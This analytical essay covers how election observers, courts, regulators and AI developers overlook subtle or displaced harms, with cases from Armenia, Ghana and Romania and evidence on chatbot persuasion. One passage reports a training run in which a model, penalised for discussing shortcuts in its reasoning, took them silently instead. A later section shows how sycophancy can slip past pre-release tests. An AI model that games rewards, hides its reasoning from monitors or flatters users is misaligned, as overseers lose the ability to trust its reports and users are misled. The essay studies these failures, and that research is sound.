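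An observer can defend condemning only the election with the false ballots. Nobody stuffs 100 ballot boxes by accident, whereas a poor country can lose 125,000 names through bad record-keeping. The observer can also measure the effect of the false ballots by counting them, but has to guess how the people whose names are missing would have voted. These are good reasons to be more cautious about accusing the government of fraud in the second case, but weaker reasons to accept the result, since the government's lead is equally false in both elections.

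If observers deliberately give more weight to polling-day fraud, they should be able to publish the weights before an election and use the same ones everywhere. They should also give a negative verdict when a voter roll omits enough names or the omissions are plainly deliberate. A mission that would accept any number of missing names as long as polling day was orderly is overlooking the omissions, not just giving them less weight.

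Missions' working conditions probably add to the bias. Kelley describes organisations competing for attention and rushing out statements, sometimes before officials have finished counting. An observer can report a stuffed box the same evening, but checking a complaint about a voter roll can take weeks. *D-Minus Elections* (Kelley 2009), a study of 591 missions, found that verdicts also reflected fear of violence and the interests of member states and donors, even after Kelley accounted as best she could for the nature and level of the irregularities. A mission may therefore be lenient about a subtle problem for these political reasons alone, and not because the problem was hard to see.

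Mochtak and colleagues looked at whether verdicts had become more accurate. They analysed 303 final reports from 1995 to 2020 by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which observes elections in Europe, Central Asia and North America. A program learned which words distinguish reports on very good elections from reports on very bad ones, and used them to score every report. The researchers then compared the scores with country experts' ratings of the same elections. The two agreed closely, and the expert ratings accounted for about 64% of the variation in the scores.

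The remaining disagreement averaged 0.06 on the program's scale and shrank by about 0.0016 a year, or 0.04 over 25 years. This may overstate the improvement if the experts increasingly relied on the OSCE's own reports, although Mochtak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the trend. The OSCE was also about 0.03 points more lenient than the experts toward Russia and its allies, which had accused it of the opposite bias. This finding is less certain, because the difference between Russia's allies and other countries appeared only after the researchers adjusted for things like wealth, foreign aid and the type of election.

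The study did not compare types of irregularity, so it does not test the subtlety bias. Reports could move closer to expert opinion even if observers still treated administrative problems too gently. Mochtak and colleagues attribute the leniency mainly to Russian pressure on the OSCE, but add that governments keep changing how they manipulate elections and that observers may fail to keep up.

### Armenia in 2003 and 2007

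Displacement means switching from conduct that is watched to conduct that serves a similar purpose but isn't watched. A government that wants both to win and to get a good report has an obvious reason to try it, since Kelley's findings show which kinds of cheating are safest.

Armenia's 2003 presidential election gives good evidence that polling-day observers can reduce fraud where they stand. The OSCE had assigned its observers to polling stations more or less at random, which let the political scientist Susan Hyde compare the stations they visited with the rest. The president, Robert Kocharian, received a share of the vote about six percentage points lower at the visited stations. He missed a first-round win by 0.52 points, so Good Authority, a political science site, suggests that the observers may have forced the run-off. This is plausible, since a six-point gap would lower his national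 share by 0.52 points if about 9% of the votes came from visited stations.

Fraudulent voting and counting were widely reported in Armenia's 2003 elections, which the OSCE condemned. Before the 2007 parliamentary election, Kocharian's side encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. Pro-government parties won, and the observers gave Armenia a passing grade.

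In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno studied 944 elections from 1990 to 2007 and found that countries tended to do worse on the rule of law, public administration and media freedom after elections with high-quality observers. They argue that good observers make ballot stuffing risky, so governments turn to methods that do more lasting damage. For example, a judge whom the government appoints to disqualify its opponents will hear other cases for years after the election.

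If this is right, displacement can leave a country worse off than the original cheating did. But the study rests on correlations, and a government's reasons for inviting good observers may also be its reasons for weakening the courts. Suppose a president who is losing popularity invites a credible mission to reassure foreign donors, and in the same year puts pressure on judges and newspapers. In the data, worse governance would follow the observers' visit, even if he would have applied the same pressure without them. Comparing a country with itself at earlier elections removes the effect of permanent traits such as its history, but not the effect of his popularity, which changes from one election to the next. The decline is associated with high-quality observers, which gives Simpser and Donno some support, because a government has little reason to hide its cheating from observers who praise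 everything. But the governments that accept strict observers may differ from those that invite lenient ones.

The Armenian example is open to other readings too. A1+, an independent television station, had lost its licence in 2002, so pressure on the media began before the OSCE condemned the 2003 elections. To show displacement, media bias would have to have grown as ballot fraud declined. If it stayed the same, the government had only dropped the part of its cheating that observers punished. The type of election had also changed, at least from the presidential vote that Hyde studied. Mochtak and colleagues found that, relative to expert ratings, OSCE reports were about 0.08 points more favourable to parliamentary elections than to presidential ones. That is more than twice their estimate of the leniency towards Russia's allies.

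Governments can also keep cheating in the same way and look for more lenient observers. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, two organisations were highly critical, while the Economic Community of West African States praised the vote. Kelley warns that if credible missions stay away from the hardest countries, observers friendly to the government are likely to take their place.

### Random observers in Ghana

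Researchers can assign observers at random more easily within a country than across countries. Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln did this during Ghana's 2008 voter registration, as they describe in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012). Party workers could inflate the roll by bringing in ineligible people to register, and could take them elsewhere if an observer was present.

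An ordinary comparison of observed and unobserved places would be misleading if a party responded to observers by moving its cheating elsewhere. Suppose each of 100 polling stations has 30 false votes. Observers go to 20 of them and prevent 20 false votes at each, 400 in all. The party moves half of those votes to the other 80 stations.

| | No observers | Half of the votes move | All of the votes move |
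|---|---|---|---|
| False votes at each visited station | – | 10 | 10 |
| False votes at each unvisited station | 30 | 32.5 | 35 |
| False votes in total | 3,000 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Apparent reduction, from comparing stations | – | 450 | 500 |
| Real reduction | – | 200 | 0 |

The apparent reduction in cheating is largest when observers have only moved it to polling stations they don't visit, because the increase there makes the visited stations look better by comparison.

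Ichino and Schündeln randomly chose which constituencies would receive observers, then randomly chose which registration areas to observe within them. This let them compare unobserved areas near an observer with areas in constituencies that had none. Within the constituencies that had observers, registration grew by about one-sixth less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. Some of the missing registrations seem to have moved nearby. But registration also grew less overall in these constituencies than in those without observers, so the observers prevented some irregularities and displaced others.

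In a second experiment, during Ghana's 2012 general election, Asunka, Brierley, Golden and colleagues found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the polling stations they watched (*Electoral Fraud or Violence*, 2019). Where one party dominated, its network was strong enough to move fraud to unwatched stations. In closely contested areas, party activists moved violence instead, which takes less organisation.

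Both experiments used Ghanaian observers and tracked movement from place to place. They are strong evidence that parties react quickly to observers. They can't show whether a government that gives up stuffing ballot boxes takes over a television station instead, a change that happens over years and affects the whole country at once. The evidence for that is still Simpser and Donno's correlations and cases such as Armenia. The Ghanaian results are also a reason for some caution about the six-point gap in Armenia, because part of it could be fraud that moved to unvisited stations, though Kocharian's supporters would have had to react within the day, which is harder when observers arrive without warning.

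### What observers achieve

Kelley found that elections with high-quality observers were better overall than elections without any. They would not have been if governments always replaced one form of cheating with another that worked equally well. She classed an observer organisation as high quality if it criticised at least half of the elections that other observers or the State Department considered highly problematic, a cut-off she called "arbitrary, but clear". Her comparison leaves out one-party states, countries that were already free, and elections held just after a war or coup.

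| | High-quality observers | Low-quality observers | No observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections of acceptable quality | 61% | 49% | 48% |
| Elections that led to a change of power | 35% | 15% | 12% |

Observers probably don't account for the whole 13-point difference in acceptable elections. High-quality missions may go where governments are more willing to hold fair elections, and Kelley found that observation works best where citizens are already pressing for reform and other countries are willing to use their influence. The outside judgments behind such comparisons may also share the subtlety bias, since an American diplomat can miss a doctored voter roll as easily as an observer can. The change of power is harder to dismiss, because governments that had found a perfect substitute for ballot stuffing would not lose office nearly three times as often.

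Kelley's results are also compatible with those of Simpser and Donno. She measured the quality of elections, while they measured courts, administration and the press, so a country could hold a cleaner election and still end up with weaker courts.

Improvements often don't last. Kemp reports that about half of the countries that hosted observers made at least some progress, but politicians still cheated in a quarter of observed elections. Good Authority describes research by Hyde and Emily Beaulieu in which opposition parties seemed more likely to boycott an election when international observers were present. They attribute this to governments that invite observers to gain the benefits of a good report, then manipulate the election in ways observers are less likely to criticise. An opposition party that expects this may boycott because taking part would help legitimise its own defeat.

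### Air monitors and a training accident

Displacement can happen without a dishonest government, or even any person, behind it. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for fine particles take a sample only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), by the economist Eric Zou, used satellite images to show that the air in monitored areas was about 1.6% worse on average when the monitors were off. The gap was wider when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local officials helped to lower pollution on those days.

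In this case displacement had a small effect on the official figures. If pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 101.6 on each of the other five, the true average is 101.3, so the monitor understates it by just over 1%. That difference might let a city close to the limit escape a penalty, but it would hardly affect residents' health. The agency could also fix the problem easily, at least in principle, by keeping the dates secret or running the monitors every day.

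The same mechanism appeared when Google made a mistake in training an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. A penalty for taking shortcuts is meant to apply to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well, so the model lost marks for discussing a shortcut. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that did not mean the model took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

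The model could have produced these figures without planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever earns more marks, and not mentioning a shortcut earned more than discussing it. A developer who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well the penalty worked. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

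In each of these cases, the displacement showed up in a second measure that the first had not influenced. Zou had satellite data, Ichino and Schündeln had registration figures from places without observers, and Google could compare the model's actions with its explanations. Election observers seldom have a comparable measure for the years between elections. Expert panels can rate media freedom every year, but they can't count the stories that editors decided not to run.

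### What missions have changed

Observer organisations have long known about the problem, and the larger ones have moved some of their work away from polling day. The OSCE's election office and the European Union now send long-term observers to the regions several weeks before a vote to follow the campaign, candidate registration and complaints. Their media analysts measure airtime and tone, so a mission can report slanted news coverage even if it finds no bulletin that breaks a rule. EU missions also commonly include a social-media analyst, a job that seemed more urgent after Romania annulled a presidential vote in 2024 over a suspected online influence campaign.

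These methods help with harm spread over many broadcasts or posts, but they help less with harm spread over years, because the slant is already in place when a mission arrives six weeks before the vote.

Recent verdicts are mixed evidence on whether observers now give subtle problems more weight. After Albania's parliamentary election in May 2025, the OSCE's observers reported that the ruling party had misused public resources and that public employees had come under pressure, much as in Armenia in 2007. They included these problems in their opening summary but still described the election as competitive and professionally run. After Tanzania's election that October, African Union observers reported ballot stuffing and an internet shutdown, and concluded that the vote had not met the union's standards. Long before polling day, the authorities had charged one opposition leader with treason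 and disqualified another party's candidate. In Uganda in January 2026, a joint African mission criticised an internet shutdown and the intimidation of the opposition.

The African verdicts were severe for organisations that have often been lenient towards their members, but they concerned obvious misconduct. The Albanian verdict is closer to the pattern Kelley found, in which observers record less obvious problems without rejecting the election. It may also have been correct, since misuse of public resources doesn't always decide the result. Three elections are too few to show whether the bias has weakened. To find out, somebody would have to repeat Kelley's coding on the reports of the past ten years, examining each type of irregularity separately.

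Missions could make better use of their own archives. Kelley found that observers make long lists of recommendations but, when they return a few years later, often fail to check what became of them. Reviewing the old list would take little work and would give each mission a baseline from before the latest campaign. In 2007, observers in Armenia could have compared the faults they found with those from 2003, noting which had disappeared, which remained and which were new.

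## Proving influence and choosing a remedy

An observer mission only has to publish its opinion, but a court usually has to find that somebody's breach of the rules caused the harm before it can annul an election or order a company to pay damages. This can be impossible when the harm is diffuse, even if nobody doubts that the harm is real.

### Ten thousand heart attacks and no winning claim

The hypothetical drug raised its users' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1.0% to 1.5%. Over two years, a million users had 30,000 heart attacks. The drug caused about 10,000 of these, and the rest would have happened anyway. A patient who sues generally has to show that the drug more likely than not caused his own heart attack. The probability is one in three for each of the 30,000 patients, so they all lose and the manufacturer pays nothing.

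If R is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, the drug caused (R − 1) / R of the cases among its users. This share is more than one half when R is greater than 2.

| R | Heart attacks among users | Caused by the drug | Share caused | Patients who can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 33% | None |
| 1.9 | 38,000 | 18,000 | 47% | None |
| 2.1 | 42,000 | 22,000 | 52% | All 42,000 |

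Between the second row and the third, the harm grows by about a fifth, but the manufacturer goes from paying nobody to paying 42,000 people, including 20,000 whom the drug did not hurt.

Some patients can use evidence about their own risk to show a higher probability that the drug caused their heart attack. If the drug adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk, a healthy user's risk might go from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the drug would have caused five in seven of the heart attacks among people like her. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has also pointed out that the formula counts only extra cases. It misses heart attacks that would have happened eventually but came ten years earlier because of the drug, so the true probability can be higher than one in three.

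A court could instead award every patient a third of their loss. If the average loss is $90,000, the manufacturer pays 30,000 people $30,000 each, or $900 million, which equals the damage it did. But 20,000 people receive money for harm the drug didn't cause, and the real victims get only a third of what they are owed. English judges adopted a version of this rule for an asbestos cancer in 2006, and Parliament overrode them within months so that victims could recover in full.

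A drug regulator can withdraw a drug because it raises the total number of heart attacks, without deciding which ones the drug caused. An election court also works with totals, because it needs to know whether enough votes changed to alter the result, and can decide that without identifying the voters. But the court has no placebo group for comparison, and it may have two days to decide.

### Romania's annulled election

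Romania's Constitutional Court faced this problem in December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW (2024), a Warsaw research institute. But he won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with 22.94%. He was due to face the runner-up, the centre-right candidate Elena Lasconi, in a run-off on 8 December.

Nobody has shown that much was wrong with the ballots. A leading deputy from Lasconi's party called the voting "the cleanest in recent years", as Romania Insider reported, though his party had reason to favor the result. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the outcome on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified notes in which the intelligence services and the interior ministry alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024).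 On 6 December the court annulled the entire election on its own initiative. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024).

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons, which mix legible breaches with diffuse influence. Material promoting one candidate lacked the labels the law requires on election advertising. The same candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero, which the notes contradicted. The court also found that misuse of social media algorithms had given him preferential treatment on the platforms, and that this had distorted the will of the voters.

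According to VSquare, an investigative news site, prosecutors have since accused a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, of helping to finance a network of more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. That is only about 100 comments per account, few of which would look odd on their own. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, explains how such comments could have had an effect. The fake engagement triggered TikTok's search recommendations, which then showed the candidate to people who had never looked for him. The study also describes a covert campaign in which small influencers praised the qualities of an unnamed ideal president.

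That second campaign complicates the account of foreign interference, because the Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for it. The party denied promoting Georgescu. EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation, found both organic and coordinated campaigns around the elections, so at least some of Georgescu's online support was probably genuine.

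The court published no estimate of how many votes any of this had changed, but the official count can be used to work out how many would have mattered. Georgescu received 2.12 million votes, about 350,000 more than the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. If the people won over by covert promotion would otherwise have stayed at home, they would have had to make up about one in six of Georgescu's voters to put him in the run-off. If they would otherwise have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about one in nine would have been enough. But Ciolacu finished only 2,740 votes behind Lasconi, who came second. A campaign that shifted the margin between them by 3,000 votes in her favour, or 0.03% of those cast, would have changed who faced Georgescu. It is therefore much easier to believe that the breaches affected the outcome in some way than to show that they put Georgescu in the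 run-off.

Romania's presidency has since defended the ruling in a statement (reported in Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). It said that the court did not need to quantify the effect of media campaigns, and that the effect was evident because Georgescu had gone from 3% in the polls to 23% in two weeks. This is a comparison with a baseline, but the rise includes everything that happened in those two weeks, such as lawful videos and voters deciding late, as well as any error in the polls, which may have missed his supporters all along. The rerun in May 2025 suggests real demand for a candidate like him. Election officials barred Georgescu, but his ally George Simion won 41% in the first round before losing to Nicușor Dan. Some of Simion's voters may have been angry about the annulment, so his result may overstate the earlier demand.

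The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) is the best guide to what the court should have had to prove. The commission, a group of legal experts who advise the Council of Europe, declined to judge the Romanian ruling. It thought a court should annul an election only if irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but that requiring proof of an actual effect would be too strict. Some countries require only that an effect was possible, while others, apparently including Romania, use the test that the heart patients fail and require that an effect was more likely than not.

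The commission also addressed the difference between legible and diffuse harm. A court can often calculate the effect of lost ballots or double voting by counting the votes involved. The effect of breaches of campaign rules is hard to calculate, but they can change a result, and the rules would lose their force if courts could not act on them. The commission therefore allowed judges to add up many small irregularities, provided they explain their method openly. It also said that a decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, and that a candidate's success online doesn't by itself show a breach of spending or transparency rules.

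By that standard, the court could properly consider the breaches of the campaign rules, but its evidence was thin. The presidency now concedes that the evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling", but maintains that later checks confirmed it. OSW called the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Lasconi, who lost her own chance at the presidency, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's application in 2025 without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the European Convention's right to free elections doesn't generally cover presidential votes.

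Investigators have since learned more about the influence campaign than about its effect. According to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025), the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, identified four companies in September 2025 that had clear links to Russia and had targeted Romanians during the campaign. He also described bots, trolls and four kinds of narrative in use since 2022, from nostalgia to alternative medicine. This is evidence of a long effort to influence Romanians, but it doesn't show how many votes changed.

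The dispute was still going on two years after the ruling. In August 2026 the High Court allowed Georgescu's trial to begin on charges of alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors have separately opened a criminal case about the annulment itself, after 600 complaints (Năstase, 2026, *Prosecutor General's Office opens ''in rem" criminal case*). In November Simion's party, AUR, published a report of more than 400 pages attacking the ruling. Days later President Dan said the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*). He had earlier praised the prosecutor's evidence of "substantial influence" by Russia. The two statements are compatible, since a court can annul a vote over hidden money while a foreign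 state is also interfering, but they show that the legal case came to rest on undeclared spending, its most legible part.

The judges had a strong reason to hurry. If they had waited for a full inquiry, Georgescu might have been president for a year or more before they could rule, and removing him then would have been far more disruptive. Still, they used the most drastic remedy available when they had hardly begun to measure whether illegal financing had affected the result. The evidence public in December 2024 gave them good grounds for suspecting such financing, but much weaker grounds for believing that it had probably put him in the run-off.

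### How much a chatbot can change a mind

Researchers can measure influence far better in an experiment than a court can after an election. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on AI. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and many had a short conversation with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the conversation moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. For GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

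Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting it to use particular strategies, especially filling its arguments with facts and evidence, increased it by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments closer to a campaign. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the effects on opposition voters were around 10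 points.

These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising, and estimated their average effect on vote choice in American general elections at zero. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

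However, participants in the AI experiments had agreed to talk to the model and were paid for their attention, while a campaign has to find people who will do so unpaid. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to scale up for now.

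Limited reach is less of a constraint when the influence comes from an assistant that people already use. Suppose a campaign's chatbot shifts the votes of everyone who talks to it by 4 percentage points, but only 2% of the electorate ever does. The national effect is 0.08 points. If 60% of voters use a general assistant with a slight political slant that shifts their votes by half a point, the effect is 0.3 points, nearly four times as large. In the second case, nobody would notice anything unusual, and the effect could occur without anyone intending it.

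An effect that small would also be very hard to prove. Detecting a shift from 50.0% to 50.3% requires about 436,000 people in each group, according to the formula for comparing two groups of drug users. Researchers need fewer people if they know beforehand how those people planned to vote, but a survey of two thousand would still be too small.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (Nature) that commentators have exaggerated the danger of online misinformation. They reviewed behavioural research and found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small fringe who already want it see a great deal. They also thought the evidence was weak that algorithms cause most of this exposure, or that social media causes wider problems such as polarisation. They recommended that platforms concentrate on the few users with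 heavy exposure and give outsiders more data. A study of Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) fits this account. One per cent of users received 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

The Budak review and the study of vaccine headlines, both of which Duncan Watts worked on, conflict less than they seem to. The vaccine study found that unflagged stories did more damage on Facebook than flagged ones. Few people see much outright falsehood, while a great many may see material that is accurate but misleading. The review is good evidence against attributing an election result to a few hundred bots, but it isn't evidence about assistants that millions of people consult every day, because exposure to those is common. Budak and colleagues also acknowledge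 that most of the research they draw on comes from the United States and Western Europe, so it may not describe a country where an unknown candidate rises on TikTok within weeks.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act looks well suited to addressing diffuse harm. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including effects on elections, public debate and children's well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company for doing either badly, without identifying anyone who was harmed.

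The first fine nevertheless concerned discrete duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for letting anyone buy a blue tick that used to show a verified identity, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission left open a harder part of the same investigation, on the spread of illegal content and X's measures against manipulation.

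The timing fits the complaint that overseers deal with legible matters first. The Commission opened the X case in December 2023 and published preliminary findings on the three breaches seven months later. It opened a case on TikTok's addictive design in February 2024 and took two years to reach the same stage. Two cases are a small sample. Dealing with the three breaches first also had some merit apart from convenience, because outsiders need an archive of advertisements and access for researchers to detect diffuse harm.

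The Commission has since moved further towards judging design. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll can push TikTok's users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission found a more discrete failure, that TikTok had not kept children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). In November it made a preliminary finding against the recommendation system itself, for what the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the "rabbit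 hole effect". Here the Commission is judging the feed as a whole, and every video in it may be lawful.

A company can answer a preliminary finding or offer changes before the Commission decides. An offer can settle a case without proof that the product made anyone ill. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, 105 days after the Commission opened a case.

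The Commission's inquiry into TikTok and the Romanian election has been slower. It began in December 2024, and the Commission expected to present results by the end of 2026 (Draghici, 2026, *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles*). Romania sent the Commission confidential documents, the first time a member state had done so about an election. Findings from a two-year inquiry can improve the next election, but they arrive too late to help a court choose a remedy for the present one.

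### Suing over the scroll instead of the posts

American families who blame social media for a child's depression or eating disorder find it especially hard to prove causation. The harm builds up over thousands of hours, and the teenager may also have been bullied, slept badly or had a difficult home life. The families also face a legal obstacle in Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

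Their lawyers responded by treating the app as a defective product. They sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks rather than the posts. In the federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers assessed the features one at a time in 2023. She let claims proceed over poor parental controls and accounts that were difficult to delete, because a company could fix those without changing what anyone published. She rejected design claims over several other features, including algorithms that recommend content.

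The first of these cases to reach a California jury involved a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. The defence had blamed her troubles on other causes, especially her family life. But under California law, negligence only has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a trivial contribution and allows for other causes. Jurors also saw internal documents about what the companies knew. Memos about a feature's effects, like the feature itself and the decision to keep it, are much more legible than ten years of scrolling.

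A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The state sued in its own name and claimed a penalty for each violation, so it didn't need to prove how much any particular child had suffered. The companies said they would appeal in both cases.

The Californian verdict settles less than its publicity suggested. It concerns one person, whom the lawyers and the court had selected as a test case, and gives no estimate of how many teenagers the apps harm. If heavy use raises the risk of depression by half, two in three depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway. Some lawyers also doubt that anyone can separate the effect of endless scrolling from that of the posts, since scrolling through dull videos would not keep users awake. The New Mexico approach,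 in which a state penalises conduct across the whole population, fits a diffuse harm better, but a penalty per violation reflects how often a company broke the rule and only loosely how much damage it did.

### The free-speech objection

Political speech is meant to influence people. Leaflets, sermons and good newspaper columns all try to change minds, often gradually and without the audience noticing. An official who polices subtle influence will therefore mostly be examining lawful speech, and effect sizes won't help to identify the unlawful speech. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive conversations were those with the most information. A rule against persuading too well would have applied to models that gave people good reasons as well as to models that made false claims.

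Political appointees might apply such a rule, as in Romania, where parliament names six of the Constitutional Court's nine judges and the president names three. Their ruling cancelled an outsider's success and kept the sitting president in office until a successor could take over. The judges may have acted in good faith, but an honest outsider could also rise from 3% to 23%, and the next government to cite such a rise may have worse motives.

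Efforts to prevent manipulation can also chill lawful speech, which is itself a diffuse harm. If a thousand people each decide not to post something lawful because a moderator or a court might misread it, no one files a complaint and no record exists. An institution that measures only the manipulation it prevents will miss this harm.

American courts have given part of this objection legal force. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave, and many of the arguments over addictive design will depend on that question.

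The objection is close to decisive against penalising influence itself. It has less force against rules that forbid concealing who paid, whether an account belongs to a real person, or what a company's own research found. The Venice Commission made a similar distinction. It could hardly see how the content of a candidate's messages might justify annulling an election, but it wanted the ordinary rules on funding and transparency to apply online.

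| Remedy | What the overseer has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding and advertising | That somebody hid it | People may ignore the information |
| Data access for researchers | That the company refused or delayed it | Detects harm but doesn't stop it; risks to privacy |
| Design duties | That a feature creates a risk the company could reduce | Features and content are hard to separate |
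| Limits on reach | That something is spreading unusually fast | Slows honest movements too |

None of these remedies requires anyone to decide which opinions are harmful, but some work better than others. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI, with or without a label saying so. Most people believed the label, but it didn't significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. Financial disclosure may be more useful, because journalists and opponents can act on it even if voters don't. If Georgescu's declared budget of zero had prompted an audit in early November, voters could have learned about the payments before they voted.

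Data access would have helped with the question that the Romanian court couldn't answer. With TikTok's logs, researchers could have measured how often people in different places saw the promoted videos because of fake engagement, then checked whether Georgescu gained more votes where people saw them more. The comparison would have been imperfect, since his natural supporters may also have used TikTok more. *The Great Data Standoff* uses the election as a case study of the access that the Digital Services Act promises to researchers. During a campaign, that access is of little use unless the data arrive within days.

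The evidence on design is mixed. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. People spent much less time on the platforms, but three months later their political attitudes had hardly changed. A design duty might do more for a teenager's sleep than for polarisation, so a regulator should say in advance which result it expects and then check whether it occurs.

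Limits on reach can work quickly. In April 2020, WhatsApp restricted the forwarding of messages that had already been forwarded many times, and it reported a 70% fall in their spread. The limit applied to jokes and prayers as well as lies, so the company didn't have to read any of them. A similar rule for elections might stop a platform from recommending any political account that suddenly grows tenfold in the last two weeks of a campaign, until the candidate files a statement of who is paying. It would have slowed Georgescu's rise in those two weeks. It would also slow an honest newcomer who did well in a debate, so the platform would need to review the filing within a day or two and lift the limit if nothing was wrong.

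## Checking what AI evaluations can and cannot detect

Courts and regulators usually judge a product after millions of people have used it. An AI company can test a model before releasing it. If the tests could detect slow harms, holding the model back would be the easiest way to prevent them.

### Four checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the fullest public accounts of such testing, describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT at the time. Staff ran each new version on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also questions about subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, they also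 checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, an A/B test gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version.

Suppose an update makes a model endorse a user's one-sided account of a quarrel in 12% of replies instead of 10%. Every reply is kind and breaks no rule. Over a year of such advice, the share of users who lose a close friend rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. With 100 million users, that is 500,000 more people.

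| Check | What it would probably register |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Nothing, unless some prompts describe quarrels; with 500 that do, about 60 endorsements instead of 50, which could easily be chance |
| Conversations with experts | Perhaps a vague unease |
| Safety tests | Nothing, because no user is malicious and no single reply is dangerous |
| A/B test | Possibly an improvement, because people like replies that take their side |

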